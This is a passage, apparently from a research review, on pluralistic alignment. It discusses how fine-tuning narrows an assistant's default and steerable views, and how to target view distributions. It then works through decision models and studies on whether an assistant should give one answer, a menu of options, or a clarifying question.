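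The researchers measured the default by asking the test questions without specifying a perspective. They measured steerability by describing one pole as a principle and telling the model it must answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both poles. To measure recognition, they described a pole and asked which of the two answers expressed it. When steering fails, this test shows whether the model didn't recognize the answer that fits a view such as collectivism, or recognized it but declined to give it.

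The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 before and after supervised fine-tuning towards one pole. The last column shows what happened when the researchers then trained the model on recognition questions alone.

| Test questions on which the model... | Before training | After training towards one pole | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
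| follows instructions for both poles | 88% | 1% | 95% |
| recognizes the answers for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default collapsed almost immediately, and steerability collapsed later as training continued. The effects were just as strong for questions about work and family, so the model had learned a general leaning rather than a list of answers. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern. Most steering failures came with recognition failures, and few looked like refusals.

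However, these figures make the loss look greater than it was. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for a few sentences, the model could still argue for the other pole. An AI judge rated how well each response followed the instruction, from 1 (arguing the opposite view) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (full agreement with the requested view). When the instruction went against the model's training, its average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so it still usually argued for the requested view, but less firmly.

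This casts some doubt on what the recognition test measures. A model that has learned to pick the individualist option from any pair would fail the test even if it hadn't lost the concept of collectivism. This would also make the recovery easier to explain, because brief training could undo such a tendency more easily than it could restore a lost concept. Dierking and colleagues note that their recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, which may account for part of the recovery, and they don't claim that failed recognition causes failed steering.

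In a smaller experiment with American political survey questions, the researchers trained models towards the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

They also tested preference tuning with RLHF. The trained pole became the default on 52% of questions when the KL penalty β was 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.001. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty's strength.) When they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to represent a dissenting minority, the figure at the weakest penalty was 93%, so the minority had no visible effect. The reward model scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, and with so weak a penalty that was enough to make it the default. With a 55–45 split, the figure was 70%.

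A stronger penalty did not reliably protect steerability. It slowed the loss of steerability on multiple-choice questions, but in free writing the model trained with a β of 0.1 ended up less steerable (4.31) than the one trained with a β of 0.001 (5.38). That comparison is uncertain because about a third of each model's answers were malformed and didn't count.

Commercial assistants are trained on many goals at once, so their makers are unlikely to cause such extreme losses. But the experiments do show that training meant to change only an assistant's default view can also reduce its ability to express other views, so a company has to test the two separately.

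### Setting the shares of different views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop the default from collapsing in the first place. In stance-distribution matching, the developer decides how often each view should appear, and training adds a second penalty for missing that target:

objective = average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

Here π is the model, π₀ is the reference model, *p* is the share of the model's answers that express each view, *q* is the target share, and λ is the strength of the new penalty. If training succeeds perfectly, each view's share is proportional to

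(share under ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β+λ)) × (target share)^(λ/(β+λ))

Suppose ordinary RLHF would lead an assistant to recommend taking the distant job in 98% of its answers and staying in 2%, and the target is an even split. The share of answers that recommend staying rises to 12.5% if λ equals β, and to 40% if λ is nine times β.

The new penalty changes only how often each view appears. If one argument for staying was five times as likely as another under ordinary RLHF, it still is, so the model keeps what it has learned about arguing well for each view. The penalty also prevents a view in the target from vanishing merely because β is very small. With equal targets, a λ of 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.1 between the best answers on each side, the ratio between the views approaches 2.7 to 1 as β shrinks, whereas under ordinary RLHF it would grow without limit.

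These guarantees apply to the ideal solution for each prompt, which would take too many samples to approach in practice. The working version has an AI judge rate each answer on a seven-point scale between two poles, then compares the distribution of ratings across all relevant questions with the target. In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded one pole of one cultural dimension and set a target for another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, while the rewarded pole became more dominant, as intended.

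The targets gave no weight to neutral or balanced answers. In the second run, most of the improvement came from reducing the share of such answers from 24% to 14%. A developer who wanted the assistant to explain both sides would consider that a worse result, though a different target could reward balance. The researchers also haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability.

### Whose views should count?

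Someone has to choose the target distribution. In the experiments on stance-distribution matching, the researchers picked an even split. A company could choose a target for a billion users, and few of them would know. But ordinary preference tuning also gives companies this kind of influence. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the workers who label training data often follow values chosen by managers or clients. An explicit target at least lets outsiders inspect and criticize the choice, provided the company publishes it.

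A company could rely on survey results instead of its own judgment, but it would still have to decide whom to survey. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that calling a model pluralistic means little without specifying whose views define success. They distinguish between an overall population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as an age group.

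A model can match the answers of a whole population and still badly misrepresent the groups within it. Suppose half the people in a survey have a sibling living near their parents, and 80% of them would take the distant job. Only 20% of the other half, who have no sibling nearby, would take it, so the overall figure is 50%. A model that advised 20% of the first group and 80% of the second to go would match that figure exactly, but it would give most people advice that most of their own group would reject.

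Checking smaller groups would reveal this error, but each division leaves fewer respondents per group, which makes the estimates less reliable. For many open-ended questions, no survey exists. Jo's results partly address this problem, since training on some survey questions improved the match on others, but the match was much poorer for open-ended answers.

Naming a population matters for Overton pluralism too, because people in different countries may recognize different views as reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a kind of pluralism and a human population to compare against. Only four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four compared responses against a population as a whole, without checking whether people in a particular country or subgroup would find their own views in the response.

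### Should anyone get a minority view by chance?

If 10% of people think an adult child should always stay near ageing parents, a distributionally pluralistic assistant would tell one user in ten to stay. Those users didn't ask for a minority view and may not know that others got different advice. The assistant's answers would match the population's views, but it would have given these users no reason to follow its advice.

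The argument for varying advice at random is that an assistant influences many people at once. If it gave every user the majority's answer, the minority view could gradually disappear. Random advice that matched how many people hold each view would give each one influence in proportion to its support. But it would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless developers first removed the unreasonable ones, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest.

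Dierking and colleagues avoid some of the randomness by matching the target across many questions. The assistant could always advise going when asked about the job, provided it leaned the other way on enough other questions. Everyone who asked the same question would then get the same answer, but each answer could still favour one side.

On questions of contested values, an assistant can address the concern about influence without leaving anyone's advice to chance by explaining the main views to every user. One view has to come first, but the assistant can vary which one at random. Drawing a plain "go" or "stay" at random makes more sense when a researcher is simulating a survey and wants the individual answers to add up to a realistic total.

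### Which views are reasonable?

Explaining every reasonable view requires a way to exclude unreasonable ones. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, a view with wide support counts as reasonable even if it has little evidence, so a popular falsehood could qualify. To prevent this, they limit the Overton window to questions with no established correct answer. If evidence settles a question, the assistant should give the correct answer however many people reject it. They also allow extra restrictions, such as safety rules.

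The opposite mistake is to exclude a good view because few people hold it. One proposal is to collect people's answers, group similar ones, ask a wider public which are reasonable, and keep those above a minimum level of support. Asking people only which view they share would exclude more answers, because many people who would move for a job can see why someone else would stay. The range of answers people find reasonable also shifts as public attitudes change, so developers would have to repeat the process.

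Even a well-chosen list can create false balance by presenting views as if they had equal support when they don't. Fu and colleagues' coverage score encourages this to some extent, because it gives a perspective that few people hold as much credit as one that most people hold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each view, but note that language models have struggled to do this accurately.

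The question about the job involves both support and certainty, which are different. An assistant can fairly say that people are divided on whether a child's duty to their parents outweighs a career, because that is a matter of values. But whether the father's illness is likely to get worse within a year is a matter of fact, and a poll wouldn't help the person answer it.

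## When a user's tastes are unknown, should an assistant give one answer or several?

When someone asks for a film without describing their tastes, an assistant may still know roughly how common each taste is. A small decision model shows how the assistant should use that knowledge.

Suppose 50% of users like only thrillers, 30% like only comedies and 20% like only documentaries. The assistant knows these shares, but not which kind of user it is talking to. Any film of the right kind is worth 1 to the user, and any other film is worth 0. This example scores answers by enjoyment, so it doesn't suit questions with one right answer or contested questions like the death penalty, where the most pleasing answer may not be the best.

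### One suggestion

The assistant could always suggest a thriller, pick a kind of film at random in proportion to its popularity, or give all three kinds an equal chance. The table shows how often each policy satisfies each group.

| Policy | Thriller fans | Comedy fans | Documentary fans | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a thriller | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A draw in proportion to taste | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
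| A draw with equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The 38% comes from 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², as in the earlier example of drawing answers at random. No random draw can satisfy more users than always suggesting the thriller. If the assistant suggests the three kinds with probabilities *a*, *b* and *d*, it satisfies 0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*d* of users. This share is a weighted average of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it can't exceed 0.5. For one person who asks once, varying the answer is worse than giving the most popular one.

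To give the most popular answer, though, the assistant has to know which one it is. If it always recommends a documentary, it satisfies only 20% of users, while choosing among the three kinds with equal chances would satisfy 33% on average. The answer a model gives most often isn't always the one most people prefer, so randomizing gives some protection against a badly chosen default. It doesn't raise the average if the assistant has no idea which kind is popular, because a fixed answer would then be equally likely to satisfy 50%, 30% or 20% of users, which also averages 33%.

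An assistant that always recommends a thriller never satisfies the half of users who want a documentary, however often they ask. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group might therefore prefer that the assistant pick either kind of film with equal chance, but this helps documentary fans only by giving thriller fans fewer suitable films. A menu with both kinds can help one group without taking away the other's film.

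### A menu or a question

Let *c* be the user's effort in reading one more option, as a fraction of the value of a suitable film. If *c* is 0.1, the effort of reading another suggestion offsets a tenth of that value. Let *q* be the effort of answering a question about which kind of film they like.

A menu with a thriller and a comedy satisfies 80% of users, so it is worth 0.8 − *c*. Adding a documentary satisfies everyone and makes the menu worth 1.0 − 2*c*. Asking the question first also satisfies everyone and is worth 1.0 − *q*.

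The menu of two beats the single thriller when 0.8 − *c* > 0.5, so *c* must be below 0.3. Adding the third film is worthwhile when 1.0 − 2*c* > 0.8 − *c*, so *c* must be below 0.2.

| Response | Value if *c* = 0.05 | Value if *c* = 0.25 | Value if *c* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thriller | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Menu of two | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Menu of three | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A question beats all of these if *q* is below | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

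These values apply when everyone reads the whole menu. If people stop at the first film that suits them and the thriller comes first, half never read the second option and only 20% reach the third. The average reading effort for a menu of three falls from 2*c* to 0.7*c*. At a *c* of 0.25, this raises the menu's value from 0.50 to about 0.83, so putting popular options first can matter as much as choosing the right number of options.

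### Asking again

Variety also helps people who try more than once. Suppose someone asks for a film in two separate conversations and needs only one of the suggestions to suit them. An assistant that always says the same thriller still satisfies 50% of users. With two independent draws in proportion to taste, the share is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.60

The varied assistant does worse on the first try, satisfying 38% of users, but better after two. It still wastes some attempts by repeating a kind of film. Even the best probabilities for two independent draws (about 61% thriller, 35% comedy and 3% documentary) satisfy only 61% of users. A list with one thriller and one comedy satisfies 80%, and it takes four proportional draws to do as well.

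Within one conversation, the assistant can see what it has already suggested, so it doesn't have to randomize its first answer to make retries useful. It can suggest a thriller first and then a comedy if the person asks for something else, which gives them the same two options as a menu listing both. The second suggestion does need to suit a different taste, because another thriller would not help someone who dislikes thrillers.

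Having many users doesn't change the value of a single suggestion in this model. Picking suggestions at random in proportion to users' tastes satisfies 38% of a million people, just as it satisfies one person 38% of the time. Variety across a population benefits users only when one person's answer affects others, as when everyone goes to the same café, or when people value variety itself. It can also help developers learn, since an assistant that suggests only thrillers provides little evidence about who would have liked a comedy.

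### What belongs on the menu?

If a person will watch only one film, a menu is worth as much to them as its best film. Averaging over everyone who might be asking gives

value of a menu = Σ *p*(*u*) × max *v*(*u*, *y*)

where *p*(*u*) is the share of users of kind *u*, *v*(*u*, *y*) is the value of film *y* to them, and the maximum is over the films on the menu. A second thriller adds nothing to this value if every thriller fan already has a thriller they like.

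Many recommendation systems instead add up the expected value of every item on the list. By that measure, two thrillers score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, while a thriller and a comedy score only 0.8. Adding up the values makes sense if someone will watch every film, but not if they can watch only a few. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, argue that this mistake explains much of the apparent conflict between accurate lists and varied ones, and that the conflict shrinks once the calculation reflects how few films people can watch.

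How varied a long list should be depends on how much films of the same kind differ in value to their fans. Peng and colleagues derive formulas for the best mix in several cases. For the three kinds of user here, the formulas give the following shares of a very long list when each person will watch one film from it.

| Values of films to fans of that kind | Thrillers | Comedies | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
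| Each film either works or doesn't, with a fixed chance | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Spread evenly up to a maximum | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| Mostly modest, with higher values increasingly rare (exponential) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Occasionally enormous (Pareto, with a tail exponent of 2) | 66% | 24% | 11% |

If good films are roughly equal in quality, a list needs only a few thrillers, and the remaining space is more useful for other tastes. Adding more thrillers makes sense when one might be far better than all the others, because each addition raises the chance of including it.

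Search engines face a similar choice. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, use the query "Flash", which could mean Adobe's software, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in Britain. If 60% of people want the software, a proportional list of ten would have six results about it. But once the first result is Adobe's official site, the next five add little. They propose choosing results to maximize the chance that a user finds at least one useful result:

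chance of success = Σ *P*(*c*) × [1 − Π (1 − *V*(*d*, *c*))]

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that the user wants category *c*, and *V*(*d*, *c*) is the probability that result *d* satisfies a user who wants *c*. The product is the probability that no result satisfies that user, assuming the results fail independently.

### Building the menu one film at a time

A greedy method starts with an empty menu and repeatedly adds the film that most increases the menu's value. Suppose each film now has only a 50% chance of pleasing a fan of its kind. The table shows the gain from each possible addition.

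| Step | Another thriller | Another comedy | Another documentary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.100 | thriller |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.100 | comedy |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.100 | thriller |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.100 | documentary |

The best menu of three films has two thrillers and a comedy. It satisfies 52.5% of users, compared with 50% for a menu with one film of each kind, so a short menu can satisfy more users by leaving out a taste. The documentary should be the fourth film added because by then most thriller and comedy fans have probably found something.

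Functions with this pattern of diminishing gains are called submodular. Agrawal and colleagues show that greedy selection finds the best menu when each item serves only one category. When items can serve several, finding the best menu is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the greedy menu has at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best menu's value.

To see why, suppose the best menu has *k* films. Adding all of them to the current menu would close the gap in value between the two menus. Because gains diminish, at least one of those films would close at least 1/*k* of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each choice therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the remaining gap, and *k* choices leave at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap. For a menu of three, that is 30%, so the guarantee is 70%. As *k* grows, the limit on the remaining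 gap approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%.

The guarantee applies to the menu's value as the assistant estimates it. If the assistant estimates that 50% of users like documentaries when only 20% do, greedy selection will build a good menu for a population with more documentary fans than the real one.

### A good menu is also a good question

When someone picks a comedy from a menu of films, the assistant learns something about their taste. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) prove that, under very general assumptions, the best set of films for offering something the person will probably like is also the best set for learning about their taste.

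Their later summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), explains the main steps. Suppose that asking someone to pick from a set of films would reveal a lot about their tastes. For each film they might pick, the assistant can work out what it would recommend next. It can then offer those recommendations as the menu instead of the original set. The new menu is at least as valuable to someone choosing a film as the original set was as a question.

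The film example shows the same equivalence. If the assistant asks "Would you like a thriller?", it can suggest a thriller to the 50% who say yes and a comedy to everyone else, which satisfies another 30%. The total is 80%, the same as for a menu with a thriller and a comedy. If people can also reply "neither" to the menu, the assistant can identify the documentary fans too.

The proof considers the value of a single choice, not a long series. It assumes that people correctly pick the film they like best, but the result also holds approximately under a common model of mistakes, in which people confuse close options more often than very different ones. The proof doesn't establish whether reading a menu takes more effort than answering a question, which depends on *c* and *q*.

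### Which questions are worth asking?

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question its value of information:

value of a question = expected value of the best response after hearing the reply − value of the best response now

Asking which of the three kinds someone likes is worth 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the assistant should ask rather than recommend a single thriller when *q* is below 0.5. "Would you like a thriller?" and "Would you like a comedy?" are each worth 0.3. The thriller question provides more information in the statistical sense, because the reply is less predictable, but it is no more useful for choosing a film.

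The value of a clarifying question also depends on what the user needs the answer for. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for an image of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

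In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate the value of possible questions and ask the most valuable one only if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. They tested this on guessing games in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and a medical condition 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for a rule that kept asking until the model's reported confidence reached the best-performing threshold. Confidence alone is a poor guide because being 80% sure may be enough to name an animal but not to diagnose a condition.

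Asking a question can also help a minority whose tastes differ from the default in many ways. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study a model in which people fall into two groups with opposite typical tastes. For example, a tourist planning a trip might generally prefer museums to cafés, or the reverse, so one answer helps the assistant guess many other details.

Suppose 80% of tourists belong to the museum group, and a trip involves ten choices. On each choice, a tourist has a 90% chance of preferring their group's typical option. Each correct choice adds one point, and answering a question subtracts one point. With these numbers, Park and colleagues' model gives the following results.

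| Policy | Average for the majority | Average for the minority | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing and plan for the majority | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| Ask about one choice and infer the rest | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

Asking the question raises the minority's average from 1 to 7.38 but lowers the majority's by 1.62, partly because an untypical reply can make the assistant plan for the wrong group. The overall average falls by just 0.02. An assistant that maximizes only the overall average would therefore not ask, but one that gives even slightly more weight to its least satisfied users would.

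### When tastes overlap

Real tastes overlap more than the film example assumes. Suppose the assistant also knows a comedy thriller that 80% of thriller fans and 80% of comedy fans would enjoy. The best single answer is then this compromise, which would satisfy 64% of all users, compared with 50% for the ordinary thriller.

The compromise makes a second option less valuable. The best menu of two, the comedy thriller and a documentary, satisfies 84% of users, which is 20 percentage points more than the single suggestion. The menu is therefore worthwhile only when *c* is below 0.2, instead of 0.3.

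Greedy selection can also produce a worse menu by choosing the compromise first. It picks the comedy thriller, then the documentary, then the ordinary thriller, satisfying 94% of users. A menu with one thriller, one comedy and one documentary satisfies everyone. When the menu has room for a film for each group, a specialist film is a better choice than the compromise. The loss of six percentage points is much smaller than the guarantee allows.

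### When people can't judge the options

Offering several answers helps only if the user can recognize the right one. If people pick at random from a thriller, a comedy and a documentary, only a third of them get a film they like. They would have done better if the assistant had recommended only the thriller, even if reading the list took no effort.

More generally, suppose people whose kind of film is on the menu fail to pick it with probability *e*. A menu of two is then worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) − *c*. Even when *c* is zero, the menu is better than the single thriller only if *e* is below 37.5%. Descriptions can make mistakes less likely, but they make the menu take longer to read. An assistant can also say which film most people like, so anyone who can't choose has a sensible default.

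Asking users about their tastes can also fail, because they may not know the answer. A visitor to an unfamiliar city, for example, may not know whether they would prefer its museums. Park and colleagues suggest asking people to compare two particular places instead, which may be easier than describing their tastes.

Sometimes an expert or a computer can choose among the answers for the user. A patient may be unable to judge between three possible diagnoses, but a doctor can order tests. Software can run several versions of a program and keep one that passes its tests, so the user doesn't have to read the others.

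### Essays, images and other long answers

Reading another film title takes a second, but reading another essay takes perhaps ten minutes, which can push *c* above 0.3, where a single answer is better than several. The assistant can still offer three options by describing each approach in a sentence and writing only the essay the person picks. This lowers *c* while keeping most of the benefit of offering a choice.

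An assistant could also ask questions before it starts writing. A wrong film suggestion wastes little effort, since the person can ask for another. But a wrong assumption in a long report may ruin most of the work, so a short question is more likely to be worth asking.

M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask such questions before generating an image. They started with detailed image descriptions, hid some details, and rewrote what remained as a short request. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that its final description recovered. This teaches the model to ask about details people often care about, but those details have to be specified in the training data. A person with only a vague idea of the image may need to see a few sketches first.

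### When an assistant acts on someone's behalf

An assistant does little harm by suggesting the wrong film, but it can waste money by buying a non-refundable cinema ticket. Let *L* be the extra loss from a wrong ticket. Buying a thriller ticket without asking is worth 0.5 − 0.5*L*, because half of users get the wrong film. If *L* is 1, buying the ticket is no better than doing nothing. Asking first is better whenever *q* is below 0.5 + 0.5*L*, so the assistant should accept a more tiresome question as *L* rises.

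If mistakes are easy to undo, acting first can be better than asking. Suppose the assistant puts a thriller in a basket, and the person can replace it by naming another kind of film, which takes effort *k*. Only half of users need to do this, so acting first is worth 1 − 0.5*k* on average. Asking everyone is worth 1 − *q*. The assistant should therefore act first if a correction takes less than twice as much effort as answering a question.

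*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that makes this comparison for requests in ordinary language. REVOIR lists what the person might mean, simulates how they would respond to a question or an action, and chooses whichever has the higher net expected value.

The tests used ambiguous questions and simulated users. In one version, the assistant's first answer was final. In the other, users could correct it. With a small Llama model, allowing corrections reduced the total number of clarifications (questions plus corrections) for REVOIR but increased it for every other method.

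REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But real people may give vaguer answers than simulated ones, or lose patience sooner. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question whose main benefit is to make a later question more useful.

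Much of the information an agent lacks is about the outside world rather than the user's tastes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, analysed 19,022 steps in simulated customer service tasks for shops and airlines. They found that 10.9% of the missing information had to come from the user, such as what they meant by a "later" flight. The other 89.1% concerned the outside world, such as ticket details or the airline's rules, which the agent should look up. An assistant booking cinema tickets should likewise ask whether someone wants a comedy, but check the cinema's website for times.

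### When people have no preference

Someone who will happily watch anything gains nothing from a menu or a question. If half of all users are like this and the other half have the tastes described earlier, a single thriller satisfies 75% of users. A menu of two satisfies 90%, so it is worthwhile only when *c* is below 0.15, half the earlier limit. The maximum gain from a question also falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25.

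If people don't care which answer they get, as with "name a tree", offering a menu or asking a question only wastes their time. The assistant can vary its answer without leaving anyone worse off, unlike in the film example, where varying the answer sometimes replaced a film the person wanted with one they didn't. Even a small benefit from variety across the population is then enough to justify varying the answer.

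An and colleagues advise that a home assistant stop questioning someone whose choices keep varying, though it can still ask when the consequences are substantial. They also suggest letting users limit the number of questions.

### Training a model to write menus

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each answer separately, even if a person will see several together. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, propose Multi-Answer RL, which trains a model to write several answers and rewards them as a set. The reward is the number of correct answers in the set, which must not contain duplicates.

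They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on DDXPlus, a collection of patient descriptions, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. The table compares sets of three diagnoses. Coverage is the average number of correct ones in a set.

| Training and prompt | Coverage | Accuracy of the top answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, run three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
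| Trained for one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |

The model trained for sets is better for someone who checks all three diagnoses, but its first diagnosis is less accurate, so someone who reads only that one is better off with the ordinary model. The new training doesn't seem to be the only cause of the lower accuracy. The ordinary model's first diagnosis became just as inaccurate when the researchers prompted it for three, and set training then raised coverage without reducing that accuracy further.

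The trade-off also depended on the task. On programming problems, set training raised the average number of correct programs from 0.98 to 1.35 and the accuracy of the first program from 29% to 49%. On questions with some necessary information removed, it raised coverage from 0.17 to 0.27, while the accuracy of the top answer stayed at 19%.

In another version, the model also learned to state its confidence in each answer. For one patient, it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. This brought its stated confidence much closer to its accuracy on the diagnosis task. But on the questions with missing information, its confidences tended to add up to 100% even though all three answers were usually wrong. A list of answers can therefore make people think that one of them must be right.

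In these tasks, unlike in choosing a film, a reference list or a set of tests for a program determines which answers are correct, whoever is asking. Nearly every film would count as a correct answer to "suggest a film", so three different thrillers would get the same reward as a thriller, a comedy and a documentary. But the thrillers would satisfy 50% of users, while the mixed menu would satisfy 100%. A reward for film menus would therefore have to depend on how many users find something they like, rather than on how many of the films are valid answers.

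*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a reward closer to this for lists of suggested queries. An AI model first infers several things the person might want, and people check these guesses. The reward then measures how likely the list is to contain at least one suggestion for each guess, weighting them all equally. For films, that would count documentary fans as much as thriller fans, although there are fewer documentary fans.

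*Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) allows for many different trade-offs between qualities. It scores each answer in a set on several qualities, then draws random weights for how much each quality matters. For each choice of weights, it finds the answer with the highest weighted score, and the reward is the average of these highest scores. If each choice of weights represents a different person's priorities, this values the set by how good its best answer is for each person.

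The researchers tested VPO mainly on mazes, reasoning, software tools and programming. On competitive programming problems, VPO did better than ordinary training when software could choose from many attempts, but worse when the model had only one. VPO helped least on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat requests, where its best answers were no better than those from ordinary training and sometimes worse. The five quality scores there rose and fell together, so one answer could be close to the best under almost any weighting. To train an assistant to write better film menus, a developer would need scores that record how people's tastes differ, not just an average rating for each film.

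## How do people fare with one answer, several options or a question?

A menu of films is better than a single suggestion only if reading the extra titles takes little effort, and a question is worthwhile only if people don't mind answering it. In the decision model, *c* and *q* are these two efforts as fractions of the value of a suitable film, but only experiments can show how large they are. Most of the evidence on *c* comes from shops and psychology laboratories, where researchers have long studied whether people can have too many options.

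### Too many jams

In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment with a tasting table of exotic jams in an upscale grocery shop. The table held either six jams or 24, and everyone who stopped got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it harder and more frustrating, and they rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with six. When the experimenters then offered a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, 12% of the people with 30 options accepted, compared with 48% of those with six.

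Psychologists call this effect choice overload. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The smaller sets averaged seven options and the larger ones 34. Most of the experiments measured either how satisfied people were with their choice or whether they chose anything at all. On average, the larger sets made outcomes 0.02 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically no effect.

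Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload. Published experiments reported more harm from large sets of options than unpublished ones, and older experiments reported more than newer ones. Surprising early results may therefore have made choice overload look more common than it is.

But an average can be near zero even when more options helped in some experiments and hurt in others. The table shows effects Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated for experiments that compared two conditions. Positive numbers mean the larger set was worse.

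| Choice | Set sizes | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | −0.36 with a clear ideal in mind | 0.72 without one |
| Coffee | 5 and 50 | 0.09 for people familiar with coffee | 0.64 for people less familiar with it |
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | −0.12 with one attribute to consider | 0.81 with six |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | −0.28 with four attributes to consider | 0.54 with nine |
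| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | 0.08 without time pressure | 1.21 with time pressure |

Many of these experiments were small, and the one on time pressure had only about 21 people per condition, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The pattern is more convincing. Choosing among thirty pencils is easy if they differ in one way and much harder if they differ in six.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a similar pattern in 99 results from 7,202 people. More options were more likely to hurt when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. Once the analysis accounted for these conditions, the overall effect of a larger set was statistically significant, contrary to the 2010 result. Zhang and Xu, in *MIS Quarterly*, note that many researchers consider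 the evidence inconsistent even across such large reviews. The conditions are more useful to an assistant than the disputed average, because an assistant can often tell whether a choice is complicated or a user is in a hurry.

### From a shop shelf to a chat

The smaller set in these experiments usually had more options than a three-film menu. Only six of the 63 comparisons that Scheibehenne and colleagues analysed had a smaller set of two or three options. The larger set did better in five of the six, though the differences were often small. In the biggest of these experiments, with 280 people, seeing three red wines rather than 12 made almost no difference. No comparison included a set with only one option, so the research can't show directly whether three suggestions are better than one.

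Shoppers can also walk past a table of jam, but someone who asks for a film already wants to choose one. Experimenters often used exotic products so that people couldn't simply pick a favourite, whereas many people who ask for a film know what they like. A documentary fan can find the documentary on a short menu almost at once, even if the assistant doesn't know their tastes.

Other differences make a chat menu riskier. Some people ask an assistant for a film because they don't want to choose, and Chernev and colleagues found more overload when people were trying to save effort. An assistant can also make a short menu hard to use by writing a paragraph about each film's plot, cast and reviews.

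Few experiments vary the number of options an AI assistant shows. The closest is Doshi and Hauser's writing experiment, in which access to five AI story ideas improved stories more than access to one. Iyengar and Lepper, by contrast, had found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. But Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask for fewer ideas, combine them or ignore them all, so their experiment is weak evidence of how the number of options affects someone who has to pick one film from a list.

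There is even less evidence on how long people take to read an assistant's menu, whether it helps them choose better, and how strongly they favor the first option. This last effect could greatly change how useful a menu is. Suppose half of users take the first film listed without reading further, and the rest find one that suits them. If 50% of users like thrillers and 20% like documentaries, a menu satisfies 75% of users with a thriller first and 60% with a documentary first. A developer could measure the effect by shuffling the order for each user and counting how often people pick the first film.

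### Questions about health

Researchers have tested clarifying questions more directly, particularly in health. People often don't know which details of their symptoms matter. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) cite controlled tests in which language models identified conditions well from complete written scenarios. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the models, performance fell by more than half, to about the level of people without a model.

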